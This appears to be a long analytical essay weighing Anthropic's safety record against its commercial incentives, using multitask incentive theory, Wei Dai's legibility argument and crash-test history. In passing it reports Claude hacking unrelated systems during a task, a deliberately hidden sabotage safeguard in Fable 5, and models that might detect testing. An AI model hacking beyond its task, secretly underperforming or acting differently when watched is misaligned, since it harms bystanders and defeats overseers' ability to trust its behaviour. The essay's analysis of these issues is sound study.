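| Supporting export controls on AI chips | Some political friends | Legislators and chip makers | The controls hold back Chinese rivals |
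| Refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control | Their custom | The companies, and anyone who reads the policy | It pleases Washington |
| Publishing long system cards and risk reports | Staff time, and bad publicity when a model has faults | Researchers and the press | The company chooses what to include |
| Giving 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund | A twentieth of the company | Investors and the public | It buys goodwill just before a share sale |

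The Pentagon dispute and the gift of shares are the hardest to explain as marketing. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide, as Nolan reported, and a company that only wanted a good reputation could have chosen a less dangerous opponent than its own government. The gift still needed shareholders' approval when Amodei cited it. Beyond the 5%, the board may add another 2% each time the company's value grows by half above a set level. The gift costs the founders money but leaves them in control. According to Anthropic's prospectus, a company the founders own gets 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder questions, however the other shares are divided. Generosity also has little to do with how carefully a lab trains its models.

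The system cards hurt Anthropic most when they contain bad news. In one, Anthropic admitted that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a danger threshold, which did not obviously help sales. An insincere lab would leave out such an admission unless it expected someone else to reveal the problem. Readers can give a lab credit for what it admits, but they can't tell what it has left out.

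Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions required substantial sacrifices, and he doesn't regard any of them as a scheme. But he thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them, in ways the public could not always see. If Anthropic had little choice about a decision, that decision is weak evidence of its values, however large the sacrifice.

### Misuse and loss of control

Several of Amodei's nine decisions concern misuse rather than loss of control, a difference that matters a great deal for hidden alignment work. Mythos was delayed because people might use it to attack computers, and the biology filters exist because people might use a model to make weapons. The Pentagon dispute was about what a government might do with a model. In each case the worry was that the model would do what someone asked. None of the nine involved holding back a finished model because Anthropic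 doubted the model's own aims.

Anthropic has a reasonable answer to this. In Spence's model, an employer can learn something even from a degree in an irrelevant subject, because the degree reflects a quality that also matters in the job. The leaders who gave up part of a lead because of the risk of cyberattacks also decide how much to spend on alignment research. If they are willing to lose money over one danger, they may well be willing to lose it over another. An outsider can therefore reasonably raise her estimate of how likely it is that Anthropic takes alignment seriously.

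She has less reason to think that its models are aligned. A lab with good intentions is more likely to do the research, but the research may fail. The two kinds of danger also differ in how clearly a lab can judge when to release a model. Anthropic could decide that it was safe to release a Mythos-class model once its new safeguards were blocking attacks in tests. A lab that delayed a model over its aims would have no equally clear test for when to stop waiting, and each further month would cost it more.

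### Calvin's counter-examples

An action counts against a company's sincerity only if a sincere company would have been less likely to take it. By this standard, four of Calvin's nine items are weak evidence: Anthropic's team for designing its own chips, its deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research, and its statement that Claude now leads 26% of its AI development tasks. The facts are not much in doubt. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) covered the chip plan in August. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) put the computing contracts at about $800 billion, more than Calvin did, and found that most of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to research and development.

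Amodei replied that the chip purchases were ordinary business and came before his September call for the industry to slow down. The better defence is that his theory requires them. If rivals follow a leading company more readily, a sincere lab has to buy chips on the same scale as an insincere one, so the purchases are no evidence of motive either way. They may be evidence that Anthropic speeds up the race, but a sincere company could do that as easily as any other.

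Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP dropped the company's commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. By Calvin's account, Anthropic was also the first company to write a second, weaker policy, a "frontier compliance framework", with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility. Sincere and insincere companies both like flexibility, so the changes are weak evidence about motive, but they make Anthropic's future promises less informative. A firm pledge can signal sincerity because a company that doesn't mean it risks having to break it in public. Exceptions reduce that risk, so an insincere company can make the pledge more readily.

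The last three are harder for Anthropic. One is the leaked bill, which Calvin thought would make it extremely difficult for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Another is a comment, made after the White House accord on AI, that "you can't do safety from second place". That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that a race to the top can work to some extent for a company that is behind.

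The other is a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked into the systems of people who had nothing to do with its task. Anthropic told Congress that a misconfiguration explained these incidents better than misaligned goals did, but later retreated from that statement. Of all the items on either list, the letter comes closest to hidden alignment work, because Anthropic was making a claim about a model's aims to readers who could not check it. Anthropic may have believed the claim when it wrote the letter. But the mistake was in its own favour, as one would expect when a company with a valuable name explains its own product's behaviour. The retreat is some comfort, since a company that felt sure nobody could contradict it might have said nothing more.

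Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled these three better and took responsibility for them. Mowshowitz interprets him as also thinking that a company that never made such mistakes would be trying too hard to avoid them.

### Weighing the lists

A single very revealing decision can outweigh several ambiguous ones, so nine items on each side don't necessarily balance. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic is sincere, then learns of a decision that a sincere company would make 90% of the time and an insincere one 60% of the time. Her estimate should rise to 60%. Nine independent decisions of that sort would raise it to about 97%.

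The examples are not independent, however. A wish to look responsible before selling shares could explain several of Amodei's nine. Each man also chose his own examples from a year in which Anthropic made thousands of decisions, and a large company's record will usually contain nine good ones and nine bad ones. According to 凤凰网, Calvin suggested a useful check, saying that if OpenAI had done the things on his list, Anthropic's employees would have taken them as proof of greed. A sceptic could apply the same check to Amodei's list by asking what she would think if OpenAI had kept its best model from the public for four months.

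The company has also described its sacrifices differently to different audiences. Amodei emphasised them to his critics. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that investors see something close to a normal company. A lab that valued safety for its own sake would want its shareholders to expect such sacrifices, because otherwise they would object to the next one. But the prospectus does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and states plainly that the company must balance profit against other interests.

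Some critics say it isn't enough for Anthropic to be more sincere than a company that cares only about money. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) argues that a company that sets out to build superintelligence under such conditions has an even greater duty to do everything in its power to change them. A lab with those beliefs should value an effective safety practice at far more than the 4 in the earlier example. If it valued the practice at 40, it would adopt it at a cost of 10 even with no market reward, and it would also adopt practices that cost 20 or 30.

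Amodei would presumably reply that if Anthropic made larger sacrifices, it could lose its place at the frontier and, with it, most of its influence on other labs. That may be true, but it makes his company difficult to judge from outside. If staying ahead is a means to safety, a sincere lab will buy the same chips, sign the same contracts and release most of its models as quickly as an insincere one. Outsiders can tell the two apart only when safety and staying ahead conflict, as they did for four months over Mythos.

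## Why competition may favour the safety that outsiders can see

Even a well-intentioned lab has to decide how to divide its safety staff and computing power. Checking whether an agent has hidden aims is easier to put off than teaching a chatbot to refuse abusive requests, because the refusals please customers within weeks, while the checks may not please anyone for years. Legibility bias is the tendency to favour safety work that outsiders can see and judge over work they cannot.

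A lab may spend most of its safety budget on visible work simply because that work prevents more harm. But if the lab would move people or money to hidden work if outsiders could judge all its safety work equally well, visibility has been distorting its choices.

Legibility bias, unlike deception, can mislead people with true information. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a South Carolina teacher who produced false scores by giving her geography pupils the answers to a statewide test of basic skills. A colleague who dropped essay-writing to drill the tested skills would produce true scores, because her pupils really would be better at what the test covers. But a parent who took those scores as a measure of the pupils' whole education would still be misled. In the same way, a lab can honestly report that its model resists 99% of jailbreaks while its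 alignment team waits for computing time.

The bias doesn't require customers either. In *Why do you think this work has less value*, an online exchange about which problems deserve attention, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord said his job required "some legible research" that a fair number of people found useful. He also said that he works far better when he has a drive to write up results, and that readers' responses help with this. These reasons are not insincere. A company has similar reasons to prefer work that gets a response, and it also has to consider sales.

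### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out when rewarding one task harms another. In their model, a worker divides her effort between several tasks, and her employer can measure only some of them. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. A bonus would encourage teachers to work harder at teaching basic skills, but would also draw effort away from curiosity, creative thinking and anything else the test doesn't measure.

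If the scores measure the teaching of basic skills exactly, their formula for the best bonus comes down to

bonus = *B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂

where *B*₁ is the value to the employer of an extra hour on the tested skills, *B*₂ is the value of an extra hour on the untested ones, and *d* is the number of untested hours that each extra tested hour displaces. Suppose a tested hour is worth 10, an untested hour is worth 15, and each extra tested hour displaces 0.4 of an untested one. The best bonus is then 10 − 6 = 4, well below the full value of the tested work. If each tested hour displaces 0.8 of an untested one, the formula gives −2, and the employer would do better to pay a flat salary than to offer any bonus.

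The market for AI models has no employer to make this subtraction. A bank that wants a chatbot to refuse abusive requests will pay what those refusals are worth to the bank. It has no reason to pay less when the work on refusals takes researchers away from studying the model's aims. Visible safety work therefore earns close to 10 when the right reward might be 4.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a builder who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. In their model, the best contract contains no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk. The builder is willing to do a normal day's work for fixed pay and doesn't care how she divides her effort between speed and detail, so any bonus for speed, however small, would lead her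 to put all of it into speed.

Few alignment researchers are so indifferent. Suppose a researcher values an hour of work on hidden aims 3 units more than an hour of work on refusals. A bonus of 2 units for each hour on refusals won't persuade her to switch, but a bonus of 4 will. If Anthropic attracts many such people, as Amodei says it does, their preferences protect some of the work that outsiders can't see. But they may not control the computing power that work needs. Delaney and colleagues also thought it unclear how a company's values would affect which areas of safety research it prioritised.

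Rewarding the visible task can help the hidden one if the two make each other easier. In the formula, *d* is then negative. If each tested hour adds 0.2 of an untested hour, the best bonus rises to 13. RLHF partly fits this case, because labs that used it to make their chatbots polite also learned how to train a model on human judgements. But RLHF leaves people in the chess novice's position once a model is more capable than they are. Delaney and colleagues noted that some proposed remedies would have done little for a company's reputation in 2024. One was debate, in which two copies of a model criticise each other's arguments before a human judge. It was too early in its development to improve the products then on sale.

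A lab can also separate the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A lab might judge its product-safety team on jailbreak rates and pay its alignment researchers a salary that doesn't depend on any such score. This protects the researchers from the temptation to switch to more measurable work, but managers still face that temptation when they divide money and computing power between the teams.

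Some critics think labs neglect the opposite kind of work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that corporate labs concentrate on theoretical risks and pay too little attention to harm from products already in use, because the findings could hurt sales or invite regulation. It cites lawsuits against Character.ai, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. This is compatible with legibility bias. Customers reward a product that seems to work, and a paper about its failures makes it look worse, while a paper about a future model does not affect the reputation of any current product. Published papers are therefore a poor guide to how a lab divides its effort. This limits what can be concluded from the count by Delaney and colleagues, in which only one of 80 safety papers built deliberately misaligned models for study.

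### How much the budget has to grow

A lab with a strong legibility bias could still do more hidden work than before if its reputation for safety brought in enough money. Suppose it starts with a safety budget of 100 units and spends half of it on hidden work. Its reputation attracts customers and the budget grows to 160, but the lab favours work that customers notice, so the hidden share falls to a fifth. The lab then spends 32 units on hidden work, 18 fewer than at the start. If the budget had grown to 300 instead, a fifth of it would be 60 units, 10 more than at the start.

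In this example, the hidden share has shrunk by a factor of 2.5, so hidden work grows only if the total safety budget grows by more than that factor, to above 250. In general, hidden work grows only if the budget grows by a larger factor than the hidden share shrinks.

A fast-growing company could meet this condition quickly. If a lab's safety budget grew by 45% a quarter, as Anthropic's revenue recently did, it would pass 250 in about seven and a half months. So commercial success could pay for safety, as Amodei hopes, even if the hidden share fell by a very large amount. But the budget would grow that fast only if managers raised it in step with revenue, and they could spend the money on larger models instead.

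The comparison with last year's spending may also make the lab look better than it should. If its founders care about alignment and would have raised hidden work to 70 without any pressure from customers, then 60 is a loss of 10. Stronger models probably need more checking, too. If adequate work would have cost 100 on the old model and costs 200 on the new one, the lab has gone from doing half of what it needed to doing 30%, even though it spends 10 more.

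### Wei Dai's argument about time

Hidden work also needs time, and visible work could shorten the time available. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI safety, made this argument in November 2025 in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to follow or in a common blind spot. The argument has three steps:

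1. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system, or to let others release one, while a problem they understand still looks unsolved.
2. Solving that problem removes a reason to wait, so the release comes sooner.
3. Nobody was waiting for a solution to the illegible problems, and researchers now have less time to find one.

Suppose a developer will release a system as soon as it has a good defence against jailbreaks, which will take two years, while an illegible problem needs four years of work. If extra staff finish the defence in one year, the developer releases the system after one year of work on the illegible problem instead of two. Dai concludes that for anyone mainly worried about human extinction, work on highly legible problems has low value or is even harmful, much like work that makes AI more capable. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders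 will then wait for the solution.

Dai's examples of legible problems include models that help terrorists build bioweapons or openly express a wish for human extinction. The illegible ones, listed in the follow-up post *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, are more philosophical. One is that AI might give people so much power that it corrupts their values.

The question of whether a model has the aims its developers intend doesn't fit neatly into either group. It is legible in that Anthropic's leaders understand the problem, but they can't reliably tell whether they have solved it. Dai's first step depends on whether a problem *looks* unsolved, so a model with bad aims and a clean record could pass. The argument therefore also applies to hidden alignment work if leaders take a model's good behaviour as sufficient evidence that its aims are good.

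Several readers doubted that leaders would delay a release until safety problems were solved. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release their systems regardless, solving a visible problem makes the released system safer without hastening its release. Dai replied that the argument could be restricted to problems that do delay a release.

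Anthropic's delay over Mythos is a case of this narrower kind, since the company was holding back the public release until it had safeguards against cyberattacks. If its engineers had finished them sooner, it would presumably have released the model sooner, with less time to study the model's aims. But few people would want the safeguards to have taken longer just to allow more alignment research.

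Another reader called Dai's reasoning "far too simplified", because much legible safety work doesn't hold up the release of any model. Dai had started thinking about the subject on hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic. The reader thought Anthropic would never delay a model because the document describing its intended behaviour was mediocre, so without Carlsmith the document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. The same reader argued that safety research is probably most useful shortly before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can produce the problems in experiments and test solutions. By then the problems will be legible, because researchers can demonstrate them. This is a serious difficulty for Dai, whose comparison assumed that the problems were equally easy to work on.

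Dai also anticipated an objection from Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, that learning to align today's models may be a necessary step towards aligning stronger ones. In that case, work on the visible problem would also help with the hidden one. Dai questions how promising the existing methods for aligning stronger models are, and asks whether even less legible problems might deserve the effort.

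The alignment researcher John Wentworth distrusts arguments that good work is bad because other people will respond to it badly. He thinks the harm is often more direct, and that work on legible problems, especially RLHF, tends to make the illegible ones worse. For example, if people reward answers that look right to them, a model may learn to make its mistakes convincing. If Wentworth is right, the budget condition is too lenient, because some visible spending would undo hidden work as well as displace it.

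In the discussion of the follow-up post, Dai wrote that alignment work inside AI labs will "almost by definition" concern legible problems. That is reasonable if "legible" means understandable to whoever funds the research. But a lab's leaders can understand problems that its customers have never heard of, and may pay for work on them out of conviction. Another participant argued that the longer a problem has gone without anyone explaining clearly how it could lead to catastrophe, the less likely it is to cause one. If so, some hidden work may be neglected because it isn't worth doing.

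### Car crashes on the untested side

Carmakers have faced a similar choice, and outsiders could measure the results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation backed by car insurers, crashes new vehicles and publishes ratings. In 2012 it added the small overlap test, in which a quarter of the vehicle's front width hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour, as if one corner had struck a tree. IIHS placed the barrier on the driver's side because every car has a driver but often no front passenger.

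IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that at first only about 10% of the vehicles IIHS tested earned a good rating and 40% were rated poor. Carmakers responded quickly. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles by June 2016, and that nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating.

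Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, checked whether passengers had also benefited. They ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings. Only one did well enough for a good rating. Three were acceptable, two were marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 was poor. Its structure moved up to 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver's-side test, and its door opened.

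Even a careful buyer could not reliably have seen the difference. When the engineers removed the bumper covers, they could see that the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue had different structures on the two sides. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but still protected the passenger's side less well. Their makers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker material only on the driver's side.

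The two sides of a car are never quite the same, because the supports for the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side. IIHS thought normal variation between tests could explain the small differences between the two sides of the Hyundai Tucson and the Honda CR-V, but such variation could hardly explain a difference of 13 inches.

The best evidence that testing caused the larger gaps comes from an older test, in which 40% of the vehicle's width hits the barrier. When IIHS ran it on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, both did about as well as on the driver's side. Countries that drive on the left also use this test, with the driver on the right, so a company that sells the same model worldwide has to protect both sides. In the small overlap test, which only IIHS ran and normally only on the driver's side, the RAV4 was much weaker on the passenger's side.

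Carmakers need not have acted in bad faith. IIHS had encouraged them to strengthen the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. But they were slow to strengthen the passenger side while nobody rated it.

IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017 and required an acceptable or good result for its highest award. *10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test* reported that ten midsize cars passed in the first round, while Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* noted that the Volkswagen Passat and Chevrolet Malibu were rated only marginal. The 2016 study had tested SUVs rather than these cars, so the first round doesn't show how much the SUVs' makers had changed. By 2023, nearly every vehicle that IIHS tested was rated good on both sides.

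Protection improved later in the back seat than in the front. IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022) described 15 small SUVs that all had good ratings in the older test, which used only a dummy driver. When IIHS put a second dummy behind the driver, two SUVs were rated good and nine poor. In vehicles from model year 2007 onward, belted passengers in the back had a 46% higher risk of fatal injury than people in the front. IIHS's *Small cars falter in updated moderate overlap crash test* explained that the front had become safer, with better airbags and seat belts that makers rarely fitted in the back, and that the back seat had not become more dangerous.

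Alignment work that outsiders can't see could fall behind in the same way without the company losing any money. Ratings have since pushed carmakers to improve the back seat too. For 2026, IIHS required a good result in the updated test for either of its awards, and 63 vehicles qualified, compared with 48 at the same point a year earlier.

The remedy is harder to apply to AI. IIHS could test the passenger's side by moving a barrier and the back seat by adding a dummy, and it knew what injuries to look for. Nobody has an equally direct measure of a model's aims, and a capable model might detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Carmakers also knew how to strengthen the passenger's side because they had just strengthened the driver's, but AI developers may find that methods that work on today's models fail on stronger ones.

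IIHS could also check its ratings against real deaths. Its researchers found that in frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020, drivers of vehicles with a good small overlap rating were 12% less likely to die than drivers of vehicles with a poor one. Outside scorecards for AI labs, such as the AI Safety Index, have no comparable record of catastrophes to check their grades against. Carmakers could also correct their neglect of the passenger's side over several years, one model at a time, because each crash harmed only the people involved in it.

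## Whether customers and investors reward safety

Businesses supply more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue, so if safety attracts customers, their purchases should show it. Amodei told Kahn that businesses "value trust and reliability", and surveys of buyers partly support him.

### What business buyers say

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed business managers and IT managers who buy AI, and compared eight brands on 18 reasons for buying. A score above zero means that people link a brand with a reason more often than the brand's general prominence would predict. In *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Advantage*, Pink reports that Anthropic scored +6 among business managers for audit-ready governance and +3 for reliability, while Google and OpenAI scored below zero on both. IT managers gave Anthropic its highest score, +11, for "stakeholder alignment", which here means getting people in an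 organisation to agree on adopting AI, not aligning a model's aims.

On "Trustworthy AI", the most important of the 18 reasons, Anthropic scored only −1 among business managers and +1 among IT managers. Its main weakness was measurable value, at −7 and −5 respectively. Buyers seem to associate the company more with controls they can show an auditor than with trustworthiness in general.

These scores are adjusted for brand size, and Anthropic was the smallest of the eight brands, with about 2% of all the links that buyers made. So many more buyers may have thought of Google than of Anthropic when asked about governance, even though Google's score was negative. Pink doesn't say how many people were surveyed or when, and the article also advertises Morning Consult's research.

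Anthropic's share of sales looks far higher than 2%, perhaps because a survey counts every buyer equally while revenue depends on the heaviest users. Survey data from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, gave Anthropic about a third of the business market, OpenAI 25% and Google about 20%. Kahn cited these figures in December 2025. OpenAI disputed them and said it had more than a million business customers, compared with the 300,000 that Anthropic claimed. But figures the two companies gave their own investors in mid-2025 also put Anthropic slightly ahead in API sales, with $3.1 billion to OpenAI's $2.9 billion.

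Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Anthropic had also passed OpenAI in number of business customers, based on data from Ramp, a corporate card provider. Ramp can see what its clients pay for, so its data are better evidence than an investor's survey, but its clients may not be typical of all businesses.

### Safety or skill at programming

Market shares don't show why customers chose Claude. Kahn concluded that Claude was winning customers largely by doing better than rivals at tasks they cared about, especially programming. Most customers whose reasons he reported fit that explanation. Figma, a design software company, had built many of its early AI features on OpenAI's models, but chose Claude for a tool that turns typed instructions into working prototypes because Claude wrote better code. IBM liked how Claude handled old programming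 languages such as COBOL. Microsoft found it better with spreadsheets and presentations. The drug maker Novo Nordisk built a system around Claude that cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 15 minutes. Only Salesforce's customers, in finance and health care, mentioned security.

Distribution also helped. Amazon, which had committed $8 billion to Anthropic, built Claude into the world's largest cloud service, where companies could easily use it with data they already stored there.

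Anthropic's executives say there is no need to choose between safety and performance, because a model that follows instructions and rarely makes things up is both safer and more useful. This argument holds for reliability, but any lab has a commercial reason to make its models reliable, so sales of a reliable model are poor evidence that the market rewards a lab for being careful.

The third quarter of 2026 offers a rough test, because Claude lost ground in quality while Anthropic was still the lab best known for safety. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in those three months, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing for a company that had been growing so fast. He blamed a period when its models were weaker in practice compared with rivals'. People disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's reputation for safety evidently didn't make up for this.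 Mowshowitz also mentioned seasonal effects and a dispute over customers' data, so the test isn't conclusive.

Price matters too. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, reported by Axios, 40% said that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential".

Many business buyers may treat safety as an entry requirement. A bank might exclude any model that its auditors would reject, then choose among the rest on performance and price. This would explain why managers associate Anthropic with audits while its customers mostly praise its code. It would also limit the race to the top. Rivals would have a strong reason to meet the auditors' standard, but once three labs had met it, none would win the bank's business by exceeding it.

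### What consumers did after the Pentagon dispute

Consumers had an unusually clear choice between labs at the end of February 2026. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract for refusing to allow mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon instead. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States on 28 February, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

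US deletions of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a day, compared with a usual daily change of about 9%, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower cited in Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026). IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires* reported that downloads fell 13% and one-star reviews rose 775%. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that in the following week more than a million people a day signed up for Claude, and it became the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries.

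The percentages make the movement look larger than it was. If one in 2,000 American users deletes ChatGPT on an ordinary day (an invented figure), a 295% rise means about one in 500 deleted it that Saturday. A million sign-ups a day for a week comes to about 7 million people. That was a big gain for Claude, which had tens of millions of users in late 2025, but it was less than 1% of the 800 million people who were then using ChatGPT every week. Some of the 7 million presumably kept using ChatGPT as well.

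All these figures come from the first week or so, and they count downloads, deletions and sign-ups, not paid subscriptions. Axios wrote at the time that the long-term effect on Anthropic's business was unclear. Claude is free to try, so a person could join the protest without paying. An experiment that varied the price and stated safety record of the same assistant would be a much better guide to what people would pay for safety. Even a lasting change would have added little to Anthropic's total revenue. If consumers supply a fifth of that revenue and their spending rose by half, the total would rise by only 10%.

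People were also responding to more than safety. President Trump's attacks on Anthropic gave the company a lot of free publicity, and users who were angry with OpenAI needed another chatbot. If people were rewarding a principle, it was a limit on what a government may do with Claude. That limit was widely reported and was unrelated to the quality of Anthropic's alignment research.

### The data-retention reversal

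In the summer of 2026, some business customers wanted Anthropic to take fewer precautions against misuse, or at least different ones. Many large organisations had zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic did not store their prompts or Claude's replies. When it released Fable 5 on 9 June, Anthropic began requiring these customers to accept 30 days' storage to use its most capable models.

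Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In one method, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through. If each variation has a 1% chance of success, 300 of them have about a 95% chance of producing at least one answer. A system that can look back over all 300 can detect the pattern, even if most would look unremarkable to a filter that judges each request separately. Anthropic gave espionage and extortion campaigns as other examples. It promised that its staff would read a conversation only if it was flagged for serious potential harm or a customer asked them to in writing, and that a tamper-proof log would record every access.

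This put two kinds of safety in conflict for customers. They bore the risk of a stored conversation leaking, while most of the benefit of catching a spy or an extortionist went to other people. A hospital or bank that had promised its clients strict confidentiality had good reason to object even if it trusted Anthropic's intentions.

Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* questioned Anthropic's new rule on storing customers' data, pointing out that records of real use are extremely valuable for training better models. Anthropic said that it would not train on the stored data, but it had not taken a step such as placing the data with a third party that could enforce that promise. Stratechery predicted that Anthropic would eventually start using the data if the rule didn't drive away many customers. Whatever Anthropic's motives, the rule was a poor signal of sincerity, because a careless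 lab would also have liked to keep its customers' data.

The rule lasted less than three months in its original form. On 2 September, TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reported a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which automatically monitors for misuse in the customer's own cloud. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that by 23 November business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

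Lost sales are the most likely reason for the change. Mowshowitz lists the retention rule as one cause of the slower third quarter and notes that Anthropic discussed the problem in its prospectus. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, presents the reversal as a case of safety policy giving way to competition. He led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left around the time of the change, but he links to a press report about it and doesn't describe how the company made the decision.

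His description is a little harsh, because Anthropic kept the automated monitoring. It had also allowed a similar arrangement from the start for customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google, where the customers' stored data stayed in their own cloud environments. The new arrangement should still catch 300 variations of a question from one account. It would probably be worse at catching an attacker who spread them over ten companies' accounts, unless the separate monitors could share their findings. Anthropic's customers and the public would hardly notice that loss.

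Strict data protection goes mainly to buyers who can demand it in a contract, and consumers have never had as much bargaining power as business customers. The June rule changed nothing for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations for safety purposes. In its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic had asked consumers to let it train on their chats, and it keeps the data of those who agree for five years. The update exempted business customers.

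Fable 5 also had a safeguard that Anthropic had deliberately hidden from users. If the model appeared to be helping someone develop a rival frontier model, it would give less effective help. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and disclosed it in the model's 319-page system card. Researchers found the passage within hours, and the policy analyst Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage". According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a 2026 essay on Anthropic's governance, the company apologised about a day later and made the safeguard visible, but kept the restriction. The objectors could act only because Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard, so a lab could avoid similar objections by publishing less.

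### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic presented safety to investors as part of its identity. On the first page of its prospectus, it says that its status as a public benefit corporation is consistent with its commitment to safety. When trading began on 19 November, Amodei said at the stock exchange that "an obsession with safety" had been in the company's DNA from the start (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). Safety was less prominent in the video that Anthropic made for investors. Only one of its 11 chapters has safety in the title, and that chapter also covers frontier research.

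The prospectus has much more detail on safety as a source of risk. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), its risk section runs to almost 70,000 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that the models' abilities may advance faster than it can develop and test the safeguards they need. It also warned that Claude writes a large share of the company's code and increasingly does its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment.

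Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that its principles could hurt its business. *Anthropic's risk factors include the end of humanity* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. The stand that brought in a million sign-ups a day could therefore drive away business customers, who bring in far more money. But the warning is weak evidence that many of them left, because a prospectus has to list anything that might go wrong.

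### What investors paid for

Demand for Anthropic's shares was strong. In its *S-1/A-3* (2026), filed two days before trading began, the company planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It sold 980 million at $83, raising $81.3 billion, about 26% more than the planned sale would have raised at the top of its price range. A separate private sale raised $26 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, 17% above the offering price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). Investors bought despite a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, which followed a second-quarter profit of $974 million, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

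A share price reflects everything investors believe about a company, so it doesn't directly show how much they value safety. The best clues come from times when news about safety arrived separately from other news. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Nobel and Turing prize winners had signed a statement calling the company unsafe. The shares still rose. Investors may have disbelieved the signatories, or believed them but seen no threat to profits.

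*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the market rewarded Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon, which everyone could see, and ignored a decline in its safeguards that few people noticed. It cites SaferAI, an organisation that grades labs' risk management, which cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. Private investors still valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. The evidence that investors ignored the grade is fairly good. The evidence that they rewarded the refusal is much weaker, because Anthropic's revenue was also growing very fast that spring and would have raised its value without any dispute.

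Analysts seem to see safety mainly as a way to protect future sales. Rolfes, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, called misbehaving AI a real investment risk that could bring lawsuits, regulation, security spending, slower adoption and lost trust among business customers. In June, the financial data company PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic on five dimensions, which included governance but not safety.

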